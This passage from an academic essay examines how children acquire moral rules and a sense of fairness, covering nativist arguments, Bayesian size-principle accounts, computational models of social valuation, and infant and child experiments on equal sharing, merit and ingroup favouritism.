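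A preference for short rules also affects judgements of fairness. The equal-split rule is shorter than the merit rule because it needs only the number of children, while the merit rule also needs a measure of work. After a run of equal-work days, a learner whose only preference was for short rules would favour equal shares. On the first day that Ana did half the work, he would call 4/4/4 fair and 6/4/2 unfair. He would have reached this moral verdict from plain cases and a non-moral preference, and many people would think it wrong.

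The length of a rule also depends on the language used to state it. Theorists measure a rule by the shortest computer program that produces it, and changing the programming language changes that length by no more than a fixed amount. That amount hardly matters with millions of cases, but it might determine which rule a child learns from a few dozen divisions. A nativist could therefore accept everything about simplicity and still ask which concepts the child starts with.

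### The poverty of the moral stimulus

Modern moral nativism grew from a comparison John Rawls made in section 9 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He likened describing people's sense of justice to describing native speakers' sense of grammar. Speakers can judge whether a new sentence is grammatical, but the principles needed to reproduce their judgements go far beyond any rule they could state. Rawls thought moral theory was probably in a similar position. He was proposing a way to describe the sense of justice and did not claim that people are born with it.

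Noam Chomsky argued that the sentences children hear are too few and too messy for them to work out a grammar from scratch, so they must be born with part of it. Three later writers made a parallel claim about morality. In "Moral Competence" (1999), Susan Dwyer pointed out that young children distinguish moral rules from conventions, though hardly anyone explains the difference to them. They think that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the teacher allowed it. John Mikhail, in *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), drew on cases in which people object to killing one person as a means of saving five, but accept a death that is only a side effect of saving them. Marc Hauser's *Moral Minds* (2006) reported large internet surveys in which people gave similar verdicts on such cases and often could not justify them.

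Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, are not nativists, but they set out the evidence that makes the argument attractive. Outside the law, people seldom state the full scope of a rule. Recorded conversations between parents and young children contain little explicit moral instruction, and most of it consists of "no!" and "don't!". Yet children as young as three have a subtle grasp of rules, sometimes after a single exposure. One can put the argument like this:

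1. Children come to apply rules that draw fine distinctions, such as the one between doing harm and allowing it.
2. What adults say and do in front of them seldom marks those distinctions.
3. So the cases that children meet fit rules that draw the distinctions and also rules that do not.
4. Children nevertheless settle on the rules that draw them, early and in much the same way.
5. So something other than the cases leads them there.
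6. The best explanation is that they are born with moral content that favours those rules.

The fifth step is hard to reject for anyone who accepts the first four, since it repeats the point about underdetermination. The argument depends mainly on the sixth, because a child may need a bias that is not a moral one. Nativists also cite experiments with infants too young to have had much instruction.

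Prinz disputes several parts of the argument. He doubts that children everywhere settle on the same rules. Some societies have approved of headhunting, slavery and killing for entertainment, and the prohibitions found everywhere, such as limits on violence within the group, are ones that any group would need to last. He argues, against Dwyer, that adults do show children the difference between morality and convention by how they react. They get angry when a child hits somebody and talk about the victim's pain, but when a child breaks a convention they talk about order and what people usually do. He also thinks that emotions such as anger, guilt and sympathy, which did not evolve specifically for morality, can supply much of what the learner needs.

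Prinz's reply to Dwyer is persuasive but limited. Children also receive far more correction for bad behaviour than for bad grammar, which weakens the comparison with language. But correction mostly concerns particular acts. An adult who says "don't take Ben's stickers" does not usually say whether Cal must stop Ana from taking them, or whether the rule protects children from another class. Prinz's objections do not explain how Cal works out the scope of the rule.

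### The size principle

*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) argues that children could infer the scope of a rule without an inborn moral grammar, by applying the "size principle", which psychologists had already used to explain how children learn words. *Rational Rules* (Nichols, 2021) extends the idea into a general theory of how people acquire rules.

May (2023) explains the principle with dice in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*. A friend has dice with between 6 and 10 sides. She picks one at random, out of your sight, and rolls it 12 times, and every roll comes up lower than 6. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but it would be an odd coincidence with the ten-sided one. The chance of 12 such rolls is (5/6)^12 with six sides and (5/10)^12 with ten, so the six-sided die was about 460 times as likely as the ten-sided one to produce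 them.

Now suppose that Cal is trying to learn a rule about other people's stickers. The narrow rule forbids four kinds of act: grabbing them, hiding them, tearing them, and swapping them for worse ones. The wide rule forbids those four and also letting any of them happen when one could have stopped it, which makes eight. Cal sees an adult point out three violations, and all three are things that somebody did. If adults pick their examples at random from whatever the rule forbids, then

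P(three examples | narrow rule) = (1/4)^3 = 1/64

P(three examples | wide rule) = (1/8)^3 = 1/512

The examples favour the narrow rule by 8 to 1. If Cal began with even odds, he should now give it a probability of 8/9. After only one example it would have been 2/3, and after five it would be 32/33. He infers that allowing is permitted, though nobody has told him so, because adults had every chance to mention allowing and never did.

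The inference depends on how the examples came about. Suppose instead that the adult comments on whatever happens in front of her. Suppose also that children in the playground do 16 kinds of thing, each equally often whichever rule is in force, and that she calls out those that break the rule. Under either rule, the chance that the first three things Cal sees are grabbing, hiding and tearing, in that order, is (1/16)^3, and she would call all three violations. The ratio is 1 to 1, so Cal's odds stay even and he has learned nothing about allowing.

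In that case, he could learn something from her silence. If she says nothing when she sees Ben stand by while Ana grabs, that is evidence against the wide rule. The evidence is weaker if she is busy, or if small children grab so much that she has no attention left for bystanders. Parents' tendency to talk mainly about what children do is therefore weaker evidence for Nichols's account than it seems, since they might talk that way under either rule.

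Nichols can reply that children treat adults as teachers, who choose their examples to be informative. He uses a similar assumption elsewhere to explain why people think an act is permitted if no rule forbids it. This assumption about teachers is not an inborn moral principle, since it helps just as much with learning what "dog" means. But the calculation depends on more than an assumption about sampling. Cal already had two candidate rules in mind, he could tell doing from allowing, and he understood that the adult was pointing out *violations*. He could have acquired the distinction between doing and allowing from thinking about causes. The idea of a violation is harder to account for, because it is already normative, and statistics about violations cannot explain how he came to have it.

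The size principle also helps less with fair shares than with prohibitions. Three children can divide 12 stickers in 91 ways, and a lax rule that nobody goes without permits 55 of them. If a teacher chooses at random among the permitted divisions and gets 4/4/4 on three equal-work days, these examples favour the equal-split rule over the lax rule by 55^3 to 1, or 166,375 to 1, so Cal should drop the lax rule almost at once. But the merit rule also permits only 4/4/4 on each of those days, so the examples support it exactly as much as the equal-split rule.

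### What learners did in the experiments

Nichols and his co-authors tested the account by showing people violations of unfamiliar rules and asking what else the rules forbade. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that participants in the 2016 experiments saw a single violation, in which someone intentionally caused an outcome, and inferred that the rule forbade causing the outcome but not allowing it. In the sticker example, though, one violation raises the odds only from even to 2 to 1. If people are confident after one example, they must have favoured that interpretation beforehand.

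A nativist would say that people are born expecting a new rule to forbid an act rather than to forbid letting something happen. Ayars and Nichols propose that people learn this expectation through what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called an overhypothesis. If you draw marbles from several bags and find that each bag contains only one colour, a single blue marble from a new bag will convince you that the whole bag is blue, because you have learned something about bags in general. In the same way, most rules that people learn forbid acts, so they come to expect that the next one will too. Someone who grew up among rules against letting things happen should expect the next rule to be of that kind.

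This explains where an adult's bias could have come from, but not why most rules take that form. According to May, Nichols answers that rules about acts are easier to follow and enforce. May observes that nativists would give much the same explanation for why evolution favoured such rules. The two sides then agree about why the rules exist but disagree about whether each child has to learn their form anew.

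Partington and colleagues applied the same reasoning to whom a rule covers. Many psychologists think that people automatically tie rules to groups. In one study, Steven Roberts and colleagues told children that creatures called Hibbles eat red berries and creatures called Glerks eat purple ones. Most children, from age 3 to 12, said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat red berries. Partington and colleagues suspected that learners might be responding to evidence instead. They showed 480 adults, and then 120 children aged 5 to 8, violations of a new rule by members of one of two unfamiliar groups, and asked whether the rule covered only that group or the other one too. They varied how strongly the sample of violations supported the narrower reading.

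The adults and the 7- and 8-year-olds adjusted their answers to the evidence. The 5- and 6-year-olds mostly said that the rule applied to everyone, whatever evidence they had seen, although their open-ended answers showed some sensitivity to it. Both the adults and the children judged rules to be inclusive more often than an unbiased Bayesian learner would have.

These results count against the view that people need a tribal bias to learn rules that cover only one group. But they also pose a problem for Nichols's theory as an account of early childhood. Partington and colleagues say that children grasp subtle features of rules at three, yet the youngest children in the experiment barely used the statistics that are supposed to explain this. The lean towards inclusive rules also needs explaining. It could be an overhypothesis, since the first rules that children hear, such as "no hitting",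 usually come without exceptions for particular groups. It could also be the sort of inborn moral tendency that nativists propose. The experiment was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

May raises the further difficulty that many everyday wrongs are failures to act, such as unpaid debts, missed apologies and forgotten birthdays. Complaints about fairness are often about failures to act too. Ben can reasonably complain about a teacher who lets the biggest children take all the stickers, even though she took none herself. Nichols's theory allows for wide rules when learners have evidence for them, but then children must get such evidence about fairness quite early, and nobody has shown that they do.

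May also suggests that artificial intelligence could test the theory. If machines failed to learn moral rules under the conditions in which children learn them, that would be some evidence against Nichols. The conditions must match because today's large language models train on far more words than any child hears, including a great deal of explicit moral argument, so their successes do not show that a child's evidence is rich enough to learn moral rules from.

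### Learning how much other people count

So far the learner has been trying to find out what a rule forbids. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, modelled a different task, which is to learn how much weight to give to other people's interests. In their model, a person values an outcome at

U = (1 − c) × own welfare + c × (a1 × first person's welfare + a2 × second person's welfare + ...)

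where c, between 0 and 1, is how much she cares about others in general, and a1, a2 and so on are how much she cares about each of them.

An observer can estimate c from Ana's choices. Suppose that Ana can give up 2 stickers so that Cal gains 6, and that Cal is the only other person she cares about, so that Cal's own weight is 1. Giving changes U by −2(1 − c) + 6c, which is positive if c is more than 1/4. If Cal would gain only 3, then c must be more than 2/5. If Ana gives up the stickers in the first case and refuses in the second, her c is probably between 1/4 and 2/5, though this isn't certain because the model assumes that people sometimes choose against their own values.

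Learning a separate weight for every pair of people would take a great deal of evidence, since a society of 20 people has 380 such weights. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore assumed that the weights come from six general principles: self, family, one's own group, everyone, people who have returned one's favours, and members of a wider circle of cooperators. They also assumed that members of a group weigh these principles similarly. The learner uses hierarchical Bayesian inference to estimate each person's weights and the group's average together, so evidence about one person helps it estimate the next person's weights. In simulations with 20 artificial agents, a learner that mostly observed its relatives and its own group soon estimated their values well, but remained unsure about the other group's values even after observing 2,000 decisions.

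The learner must still decide which values to adopt. In the model he moves towards the values of people he cares about, beginning with a caregiver, and tries to make his principles consistent with his attachments. Someone who gives outsiders little weight and then grows fond of one may end up giving more weight to all of them. When 25 per cent of agents in each generation became attached to someone chosen at random, principles favouring outsiders became dominant after only three generations. With 5 per cent there was little change, and without the drive for consistency principles hardly changed at either rate. The agents in the simulation arrived at values that nobody they observed had held, which is a useful answer to the worry that learning from examples can only reproduce the values of the previous generation.

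The model's results come from simulations, not from children, so they show only what could happen. The model also assumes that the learner already gives other people's welfare some weight, an inclination that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say is part of a universal human core of morality. They leave open whether sensitivity to the six principles is inborn or learned. Kleiman-Weiner's later *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"* (2019) argues that if the moral information in what we perceive is too poor, something else in the mind must make up the difference. It proposes our ability to model other people's beliefs, desires and intentions, which is less distinctly moral than concern for their welfare. This ability explains how Cal finds out what Ana values. But Cal could have it and still not care what happens to her, so it cannot replace the concern for others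 that the 2017 model assumes.

That concern is also quite different from fairness. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues concede that their model has no notion of proportionality, so it cannot express the merit rule. It has trouble with the equal-split rule as well. Suppose a teacher gives all three children the same weight and each sticker does its owner the same amount of good. All 91 divisions then have the same total value, and the model does not rank 4/4/4 above 12/0/0. If each extra sticker does a child less good than the one before, the model ranks equal shares first, but only because they produce the most welfare.

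*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) builds on this theory, treating each person's moral preferences as a variation on a group norm. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) tested a related model on people watching others play dictator games, in which one player chooses between two divisions of a payoff and the other has to accept the result. Observers tried to predict what a player would do next, and the model updated a probability distribution over that player's motives after every choice. It matched the observers' predictions better than both non-Bayesian models and over 15,000 models that sorted players into fixed types such as "selfish" or "generous". People seem to learn how much a particular stranger cares about others, rather than assigning the stranger to a type.

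Most players gave a stranger's payoff some positive weight, but they weighted their own about nine times as heavily. They also disliked inequality for its own sake, and minded being ahead more than being behind, the reverse of the usual finding. Stanley and colleagues found antisocial preferences more common than earlier estimates suggested, so a learner that assumed everyone wishes others well would misread some players. Because the players were not young children, their choices cannot show whether the positive weight most of them gave a stranger's payoff was inborn or learned.

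## What infants and young children count as fair

Any account of where the concept of fairness comes from has to fit what young children expect, say and do. By the age of seven or eight, many children will give up something of their own to avoid an unfair split. Several psychologists have argued, based on how long infants look at a split, that even infants expect equal shares. If they are right, this seems to support the nativist view.

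### How looking can reveal an expectation

Researchers who use the looking-time method assume that infants look longer at what they did not expect. An infant sits on a parent's lap and watches a scene, such as a woman about to hand out biscuits. The researchers then show an outcome that fits the supposed expectation and one that violates it, either to the same infant in turn or to different infants. Observers time how long the infants look at each outcome. If infants look longer at the violation, the researchers infer that they expected the other outcome.

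Infants may also look longer at something simply because it is new to them. Shari Liu, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, gave OneNeuro (2024) the example of a ball that floats in mid-air. Babies may stare at it because it breaks the laws of physics as they know them, or only because they have never seen anything like it. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024), a review of 76 studies that Liu co-authored, reports that both kinds of novelty make infants look longer. The studies dealt with objects and agents rather than fairness, but the same problem arises when one plate holds more biscuits than another. Infants also sometimes look longer at what is familiar. *What's in a looking time preference?* examines whether some published results are "sign errors", meaning statistically significant findings that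 point in the wrong direction.

### Crackers, milk and plastic cookies

Schmidt and Sommerville (2011), in *Fairness Expectations and Altruistic Sharing in 15-Month-Old Human Infants*, showed 47 infants films of a woman sharing food between two other women. In one film she had four crackers and in the other a pitcher of milk, and a black screen hid how much each recipient got. The infants then saw two still pictures, a fair one in which each recipient had two crackers and an unfair one in which one had three and the other had one. Averaged over both films, the infants looked at the unfair picture for 10.6 seconds and the fair one for 8.1. When the researchers showed the same food without the people, the difference disappeared, so the infants did not simply prefer uneven amounts.

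Individual infants varied a good deal around these averages. In a second task, a stranger asked the infants for one of two toys. Of the 38 who provided usable results, only 21 had looked longer at the unfair picture. Twelve infants gave the stranger the toy they preferred, and 11 of them had looked longer at the unfair picture. Fourteen gave her the other toy, and 12 of them had looked longer at the fair picture. Schmidt and Sommerville suggest that the second group was attending to physical movement. The woman in the film had spent 15 per cent longer serving the person who would have more in the unfair picture, so an equal result might have looked odd to them. That is possible, but it means interpreting a long look at the unfair picture as a moral response and a long look at the fair one as a response to movement. The comparison included only 26 infants, so it would be unwise to rely on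 it until somebody repeats it.

In *Do Infants Have a Sense of Fairness?* (2012), Stephanie Sloane, Renée Baillargeon and David Premack tested slightly older children. Their 19-month-olds looked longer when an experimenter gave two items to one puppet and none to another than when she gave each puppet one. In a second experiment, 21-month-olds watched two people who had been told to tidy up some toys. The infants expected both people to get a reward if both had worked, but not if one had done all the work while the other played. This held only when the experimenter could see who had worked. *Social Influences on Early Fairness Expectations in Toddlers* (2025) cites the result as a sign that infants' expectations are more subtle than simple equality. The result looks like an early version of the merit rule, although giving an idler nothing is much simpler than dividing 12 stickers 6/4/2.

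The boldest claim is that infants expect equal division in their first year. Buyukozer Dawkins, Sloane and Baillargeon (2019), in *Do Infants in the First Year of Life Expect Equal Resource Allocations?*, tested 120 infants aged 9 months and 40 aged 4 months. In their first experiment, two penguin puppets danced until a woman arrived with two plastic cookies and said, "I have cookies!" The penguins answered "Yay, yay!" and she gave them one each or gave both to the same penguin. The 9-month-olds looked at the unequal division for 23.0 seconds on average and at the equal one for 14.1. Their looking times did not differ significantly when the penguins neither moved nor spoke, or in a second experiment when the woman only lifted covers to reveal cookies that the penguins already had. The 4-month-olds also looked longer when one dancing penguin got both cookies.

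Ten infants contributed to each average in the first experiment, and the results depend partly on which infants the researchers excluded. Across the three experiments with 9-month-olds, they excluded five infants whose looking times were extreme for their group. All five had seen the equal division. A trial could not end until the infant had looked for at least 8 seconds, so these infants had probably looked for unusually long, and excluding them widened the gap in looking times between the unequal and equal divisions. But the gap would have remained if they had been included. Four of the five belonged to groups expected to show an effect, and if all four had looked for the full 45 seconds allowed, the average for the equal division in those groups would have risen from 14.7 to 18.2 seconds, still below the 22.8 seconds for the unequal division. The researchers also excluded 15 infants who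 looked until the time ran out, and how this affected the gap depends on which division those infants had seen.

*Fairness informs social decision making in infancy* recounts that other researchers had found no expectation of equal sharing at 6 and 9 months. Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues describe two ways to explain the conflicting findings. On the "shift" hypothesis, infants learn at around 10 months, from parents, siblings and others, that people usually share things equally. On the "continuity" hypothesis, infants have this expectation from very early on, but young infants can show it only in simple cases. The earlier study had divided four items 2:2 or 3:1, so Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues also tried four cookies, and their 9-month-olds looked about equally long at both divisions. The researchers take this to support continuity, because infants of the same age could detect a 2:0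 split but not a 3:1 split.

The result could also mean that infants expect only that everyone will get something. When someone divides two cookies between two penguins, 1:1 is the only division in which nobody goes without. An infant with this expectation would be surprised by 2:0 but not by 3:1, which is how the 9-month-olds seemed to react. Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues do consider that young infants may at first notice a violation only when one recipient gets nothing, but they treat this as a limit on what infants can detect. It might equally be a limit on what infants expect. If so, the first-year results support the lax rule that nobody goes without, and the earliest evidence for the equal-split rule comes from studies in the second year that used 3:1 divisions. A test with four cookies divided 4:0 and 3:1 would not separate the two readings, since both predict surprise only at 4:0.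 A 7:1 division would do better, because even an infant who can't tell 3 from 1 should easily see a difference that large.

### Supporting one's own group

Bian, Sloane and Baillargeon (2018), in *Infants expect ingroup support to override fairness when resources are limited*, tested whether young children expect fairness or group loyalty to prevail when the two conflict. Children aged one and a half and two and a half watched a puppet who could give items to two others, one of its own kind and one of a different kind. It gave away two items, either one to each puppet, both to the one of its own kind, or both to the other. The only other thing the researchers varied was whether the puppet had brought two items or three.

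When there were three items, enough for every puppet including the one handing them out, the children looked longer if one recipient got two items and the other none, whichever recipient it was, than if each got one. When there were two items, enough only for that puppet's own group, the children looked longer if the outsider got anything, so the equal split they had expected with three items now surprised them.

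In Stanford News' *When resources are limited, infants will favor group loyalty over fairness*, Lin Bian says that principles of fairness and ingroup support guide infants' reasoning. Slightly older children behave similarly. In *Preschoolers Favor Their Ingroup When Resources Are Limited*, Lee, Esposito and Setoh (2018) had 202 children in Singapore, aged two to four, divide toys between puppets, and found that the children favoured their ingroup when resources were limited.

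These results are evidence against infants simply applying a fixed equal-split rule. They are compatible with a rule that has an exception for scarcity, the kind of pattern McKeever and Ridge think a learner could acquire. But the infants' expectation may not be about fairness at all, since adults also expect people to look after their friends when there is not enough to go round, and many of them think it unfair.

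### From surprise to disapproval

Even if infants expect equal shares, they may have a belief only about what will happen, not about what ought to happen. An infant who stares at a floating ball presumably does not think that the ball has done anything wrong. To conclude from a long look that infants judge an unequal share to be unfair, we would need evidence that they hold the sharer to a standard and do not merely find her unusual.

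Schmidt and Sommerville argue that the link between sharing toys and surprise at unequal division is evidence that infants have more than knowledge of a convention. If infants only knew the convention that people divide goods equally, they say, the generous ones would have no reason to be the most surprised when somebody broke it. But an infant who is especially interested in people might both notice how they share and be readier to hand a favourite toy to a stranger. The link, if real, suggests that social interest or concern for others is involved, but it does not show that the infant thinks anyone has done wrong.

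A preregistered study from February 2026 makes the predictive reading more plausible. In *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions*, each of about 160 infants saw an agent in one of five roles (aggressor, protector, bystander, victim or random mover) and later saw that agent share. How long the infants looked at fair and unfair divisions depended on the agent's earlier role. Across all conditions, the difference between fair and unfair narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Infants would respond this way if they predicted each agent's behaviour from its past. Infants who hold a norm of fairness might also respond this way, since people who think everyone should share fairly can still expect a bully not to.

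Infants' choices are better evidence of evaluation than their looking times. *Fairness informs social decision making in infancy* reports that infants aged 13 and 17 months more often took a toy from someone who had shared equally than from someone who had not. Surprise alone would not explain this preference. But the infants might have been acting out of self-interest, because someone who gives everything to one person could well give them nothing.

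Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues also review an experiment on praise and blame. Infants of 15 months watched one woman share equally and another unequally, then saw photographs of both while a voice said things like "She's a good girl!" or "She's a bad girl!" They looked longer at the unfair woman when they heard praise, but equally at both women when they heard blame. One explanation is that infants look longer at whichever woman the words don't fit, and also longer at anyone who has behaved badly. With praise, both tendencies draw them to the unfair woman, and with blame the tendencies cancel out. This may be correct, but the second tendency alone could have explained the results if infants had looked longer at the unfair woman in both conditions.

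Meristo and Surian (2014), in *Infants Distinguish Antisocial Actions Directed towards Fair and Unfair Agents*, report a similarly puzzling result. Their 10-month-olds looked longer when a third character hit or robbed an unfair sharer than when it attacked a fair one. If infants always look longer at what surprises them, these infants expected the attacker to target the fair sharer, which is not what an early sense of justice would lead us to predict. Meristo and Surian conclude more cautiously that infants evaluate agents by how they share. The result shows that the infants told the two sharers apart, but not what they thought of either.

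In *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants*, Surian, Parise and Geraci (2025) propose that infants may have a core concept of justice with four aspects, which are impartiality, agency, obligatoriness and conflicting claims. They find some evidence for the first three. The evidence for impartiality and agency is reasonable, because infants respond to who shares and who receives, and they stop expecting equal shares when the recipients are inanimate. Obligatoriness would make the concept normative, but showing that infants grasp it takes more than showing that they link unequal sharers with scolding voices, since a puppy can learn to link chewing a shoe with a cross voice without having a concept of obligation.

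### The warning from the hill experiment

The best-known evidence of moral evaluation in infancy concerns helping. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a character trying to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up and a third pushed it down, and most infants then reached for the helper. Later claims about infant morality, including some about fairness, built on this finding.

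A consortium of laboratories called ManyBabies repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2024), tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories and included 567 of them, aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months, in the analysis. The helper was preferred by 49.34 per cent. In a control condition in which the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85 per cent preferred the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. Hamlin co-wrote the paper. She had also advised Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, who found in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020) that 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper.

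These failures do not directly refute the work on fairness. The infants saw helping rather than sharing, and the researchers recorded which character they reached for rather than how long they looked. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) found a preference for helpers by measuring looking, and suggests that reaching may be a noisier measure. But the experiments in which infants choose between a fair and an unfair sharer use much the same method as the hill experiment, and they were the ones that seemed to show more than surprise at unfairness.

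Pooling all the studies gives a more favourable result. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, a recent meta-analysis of 181 results from 4,036 infants, estimates that 64 per cent of infants prefer characters who help, comfort or share fairly, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 61 to 68. It finds no evidence of publication bias, but larger studies reported smaller effects. An earlier meta-analysis by Margoni and Surian did find signs of publication bias, and they suspected that some researchers had not published disappointing results. When small studies favour an effect and the largest one finds nothing, it is sensible to give more weight to the largest, at least for the task it used. No study of comparable size has tested how long infants look at fair and unfair divisions, so the findings in this area are promising but still uncertain.

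### What children do when fairness costs them something

From about three, psychologists can offer children real sweets and stickers and see what they do. Ernst Fehr, Helen Bernhard and Bettina Rockenbach (2008) did this with 229 Swiss children aged three to eight in *Egalitarianism in young children*. Each child chose between two divisions of sweets with another child who was not present:

| Game | Equal option (self, other) | Unequal option (self, other) |
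|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Envy | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Sharing | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |

In the first two games the child gets one sweet whatever she chooses, but in the third she gets fewer sweets if she chooses the equal option. At three and four, the great majority of children behaved selfishly. By seven and eight, most chose the equal option in the prosocial and envy games. Fewer chose it in the sharing game, though far more than among the three- and four-year-olds. Children also treated members of their own playschool or school better than outsiders, much as the infants in Bian's study expected puppets to do.

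In the model by Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, a person gives weight c to another's welfare. If a sweet does the other child some good, a child who chooses (1, 1) over (1, 0) in the prosocial game must have c greater than 0. She should then choose (1, 2) over (1, 1) in the envy game, since the other child gains and she loses nothing. A child who picks the equal option in both games therefore cannot just be adding up her own welfare and a fixed fraction of somebody else's. She cares how the two amounts compare, so fairness at this age is already different from kindness.

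Children can object to an unequal split because they get less than another person (disadvantageous inequity) or because they get more (advantageous inequity). Nylund's thesis on 120 children aged four to eight describes the general finding that children object to getting less at an earlier age than they object to getting more. A child who says "that's not fair!" may therefore mind only getting less.

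### The extra eraser

In *Children Discard a Resource to Avoid Inequity* (Shaw and Olson, 2012), children between six and eight threw away one of five erasers so that Dan and Mark would get two each. Nylund notes that children of that age would even discard an eraser they could have kept for themselves. This is hard to explain as kindness, because throwing the eraser away benefits nobody, or as envy, because the child gives up her own eraser.

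Children may still be acting fairly to protect their reputation. Shaw told the Yale Daily News (2012) that the behaviour "is really more about appearing fair", because children know that others will be upset with them if they have more. He and other colleagues tested this in *Children Develop a Veil of Fairness* (2014). Most 6- to 8-year-olds behaved fairly when the experimenter knew what they had chosen, but fewer did when they could be unfair and still look fair. In another experiment, children aged 6 to 11 had to split a good prize and a bad one between themselves and someone else. Older children were much more likely to toss a coin in private to decide, but they then reported winning more often than chance would predict. They had evidently learned what a fair procedure looks like and how to fake one. They could still have had the concept of fairness, because someone who wants to appear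 fair must know what other people would count as fair.

Another experiment suggests that children object to favouritism more than to inequality. Researchers gave a child and another child named Mark one eraser each and had one left over (Medical Xpress, 2016). When the child could either keep the extra eraser or bin it, 7- and 8-year-olds tended to bin it, while 4- to 6-year-olds tended to keep it. When the child could either give it to Mark or bin it, the older children tended to give it to him and the younger ones to bin it. Giving Mark the eraser made the split just as unequal as keeping it, so older children who disliked inequality itself would have binned it both times.

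A concern about partiality also helps explain how children divide five erasers between Dan and Mark. If a child gives Dan the fifth eraser for no reason, she is favouring him. If Dan did more of the cleaning, she has a reason that Mark could accept, and most children are then happy to give Dan three and Mark two. When she gives up her own claim to an eraser, she isn't favouring anyone at Mark's expense. This one concern could produce all three responses, so she need not have moved from an equal-split rule to a merit rule.

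Children of this age also consider the value of items as well as their number. Shaw and Olson (2013), in *All inequality is not equal*, had an experimenter give one boy three erasers and another boy one, then asked 6- to 8-year-olds to hand out two more items. When these were also erasers, 24 of 28 children gave both to the boy who had less, which made the totals equal. When they were jars of Play-Doh, 16 of 28 did so. When they were 20-dollar bills, only 5 of 28 did, and the other 23 gave one bill to each boy. Giving both bills to the boy with one eraser would have equalised the number of items, but it would have more than made up for his two missing erasers and left the boys less equal overall. An observer who recorded only the number of items would have found no stable rule in the children's choices.

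Children seem to expect merit to be rewarded before they start sharing according to it. Shaw and Olson note that 3- and 4-year-olds are reluctant to share unequally between others when they can share equally, even if one person did more work, and that children usually stick to equal shares until about six. Yet the 21-month-olds in Sloane's experiment apparently did take work into account. Perhaps preschoolers understand merit but think equal shares are safer, or perhaps the infants had noticed only that people who don't do as they are told don't get rewarded.

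### Endorsing a norm without following it

Younger children keep more than their share even though they know they should share equally. Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won't*, recruited children aged three to eight at Boston's Museum of Science and gave each one four scratch-and-sniff stickers to divide with another child they would never meet. Children of every age said they should share the stickers equally. The seven- and eight-year-olds mostly did so, but the younger ones kept most or all of them.

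When Smith and colleagues asked children to predict what they would do, those aged three to six correctly said that they would favour themselves, and those aged seven and eight correctly said that they would share equally. The younger children's accurate predictions suggest that they hadn't meant to share and then given in to temptation. Scores on a test of self-control didn't explain the change with age either. Smith and colleagues conclude that even 3-year-olds know the norm, and that children give it more weight as they get older.

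Looking times in the infant studies cannot distinguish "she will share equally" from "she ought to share equally", because an infant with either thought would look longer when she doesn't. The young children in Boston said that they should share equally but predicted that they would not, so their "should" wasn't a forecast. It also wasn't a way of getting what they wanted, since it went against their own interests.

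A sceptic could reply that the children were only repeating what adults tell them. Cal might say that he should give Ben two stickers the way he says that Paris is the capital of France. It would help to know whether he also feels guilty, protests on behalf of a stranger, or thinks that the rule would hold even if the teacher cancelled it. Thinking that it would still hold would suggest that he sees it as a moral rule and not a convention. According to *No Fair!* (2026), it is still unclear whether children think unfair shares break a moral rule or a convention. But few philosophers would say that a child lacks a norm because she breaks it, since adults who cheat on their taxes may well know that they shouldn't.

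### Equal amounts or equal respect

Jan Engelmann and Michael Tomasello argued in *Children's Sense of Fairness as Equal Respect* (2019) that psychologists have paid too much attention to quantities. In their view, children care less about how many stickers they get than about whether they are treated as equals. If Ana gives Ben six stickers and Cal two, Cal minds being treated as someone who matters less. They think this sense of fairness appears at about three and grows out of working together, because partners who need each other come to see each other as equals.

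In *Children's Sense of Fairness as Equal Respect*, a commentary criticising an article of the same title, Surian and Margoni (2020) report that even preschoolers object to having more than someone else, provided the two have first worked together. Preschoolers also accept unequal shares that result from merit or a fair procedure. In an experiment by Patricia Grocke, Federico Rossano and Tomasello (2015), groups of three 5-year-olds used a spinning wheel to allot three unequal packages of rewards. When the wheel gave each child the same chance of each package, the children mostly accepted the outcome. When the wheel was biased, they often tried to change the rules, and afterwards they called the procedure unfair.

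The wheel is weaker evidence for respect than it looks. Suppose that the packages held 6, 4 and 2 stickers. With a fair wheel, each child could expect

(1/3 × 6) + (1/3 × 4) + (1/3 × 2) = 4

stickers before the spin. Someone who thinks that children care about amounts can say that they wanted equal *expected* amounts and got them. The eraser that went to Mark is harder to explain in this way, because the child who gave it to him knew for certain that he would end up with more. Respect explains that case well. Nobody insults Mark by giving him the larger share, and the child who gives it has chosen her own smaller one.

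Surian and Margoni object to the claim that collaboration is the main setting in which the sense of fairness develops. The infant studies suggest why. If 9-month-olds, or even 15-month-olds, already have a sense of fairness, it can't have come from joint projects that they are too young to undertake. Engelmann and Tomasello could reply that infants have expectations about sharing and that respect comes later. Whether this reply works again depends on whether infants' surprise shows disapproval, which the looking-time studies haven't settled. Engelmann and Tomasello's view still has the advantage of accounting for children's complaints about procedures as well as shares. It also counts against the simplest meaning claim, because a record of who got what would leave out what the children were responding to.

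### Which findings favour the nativist

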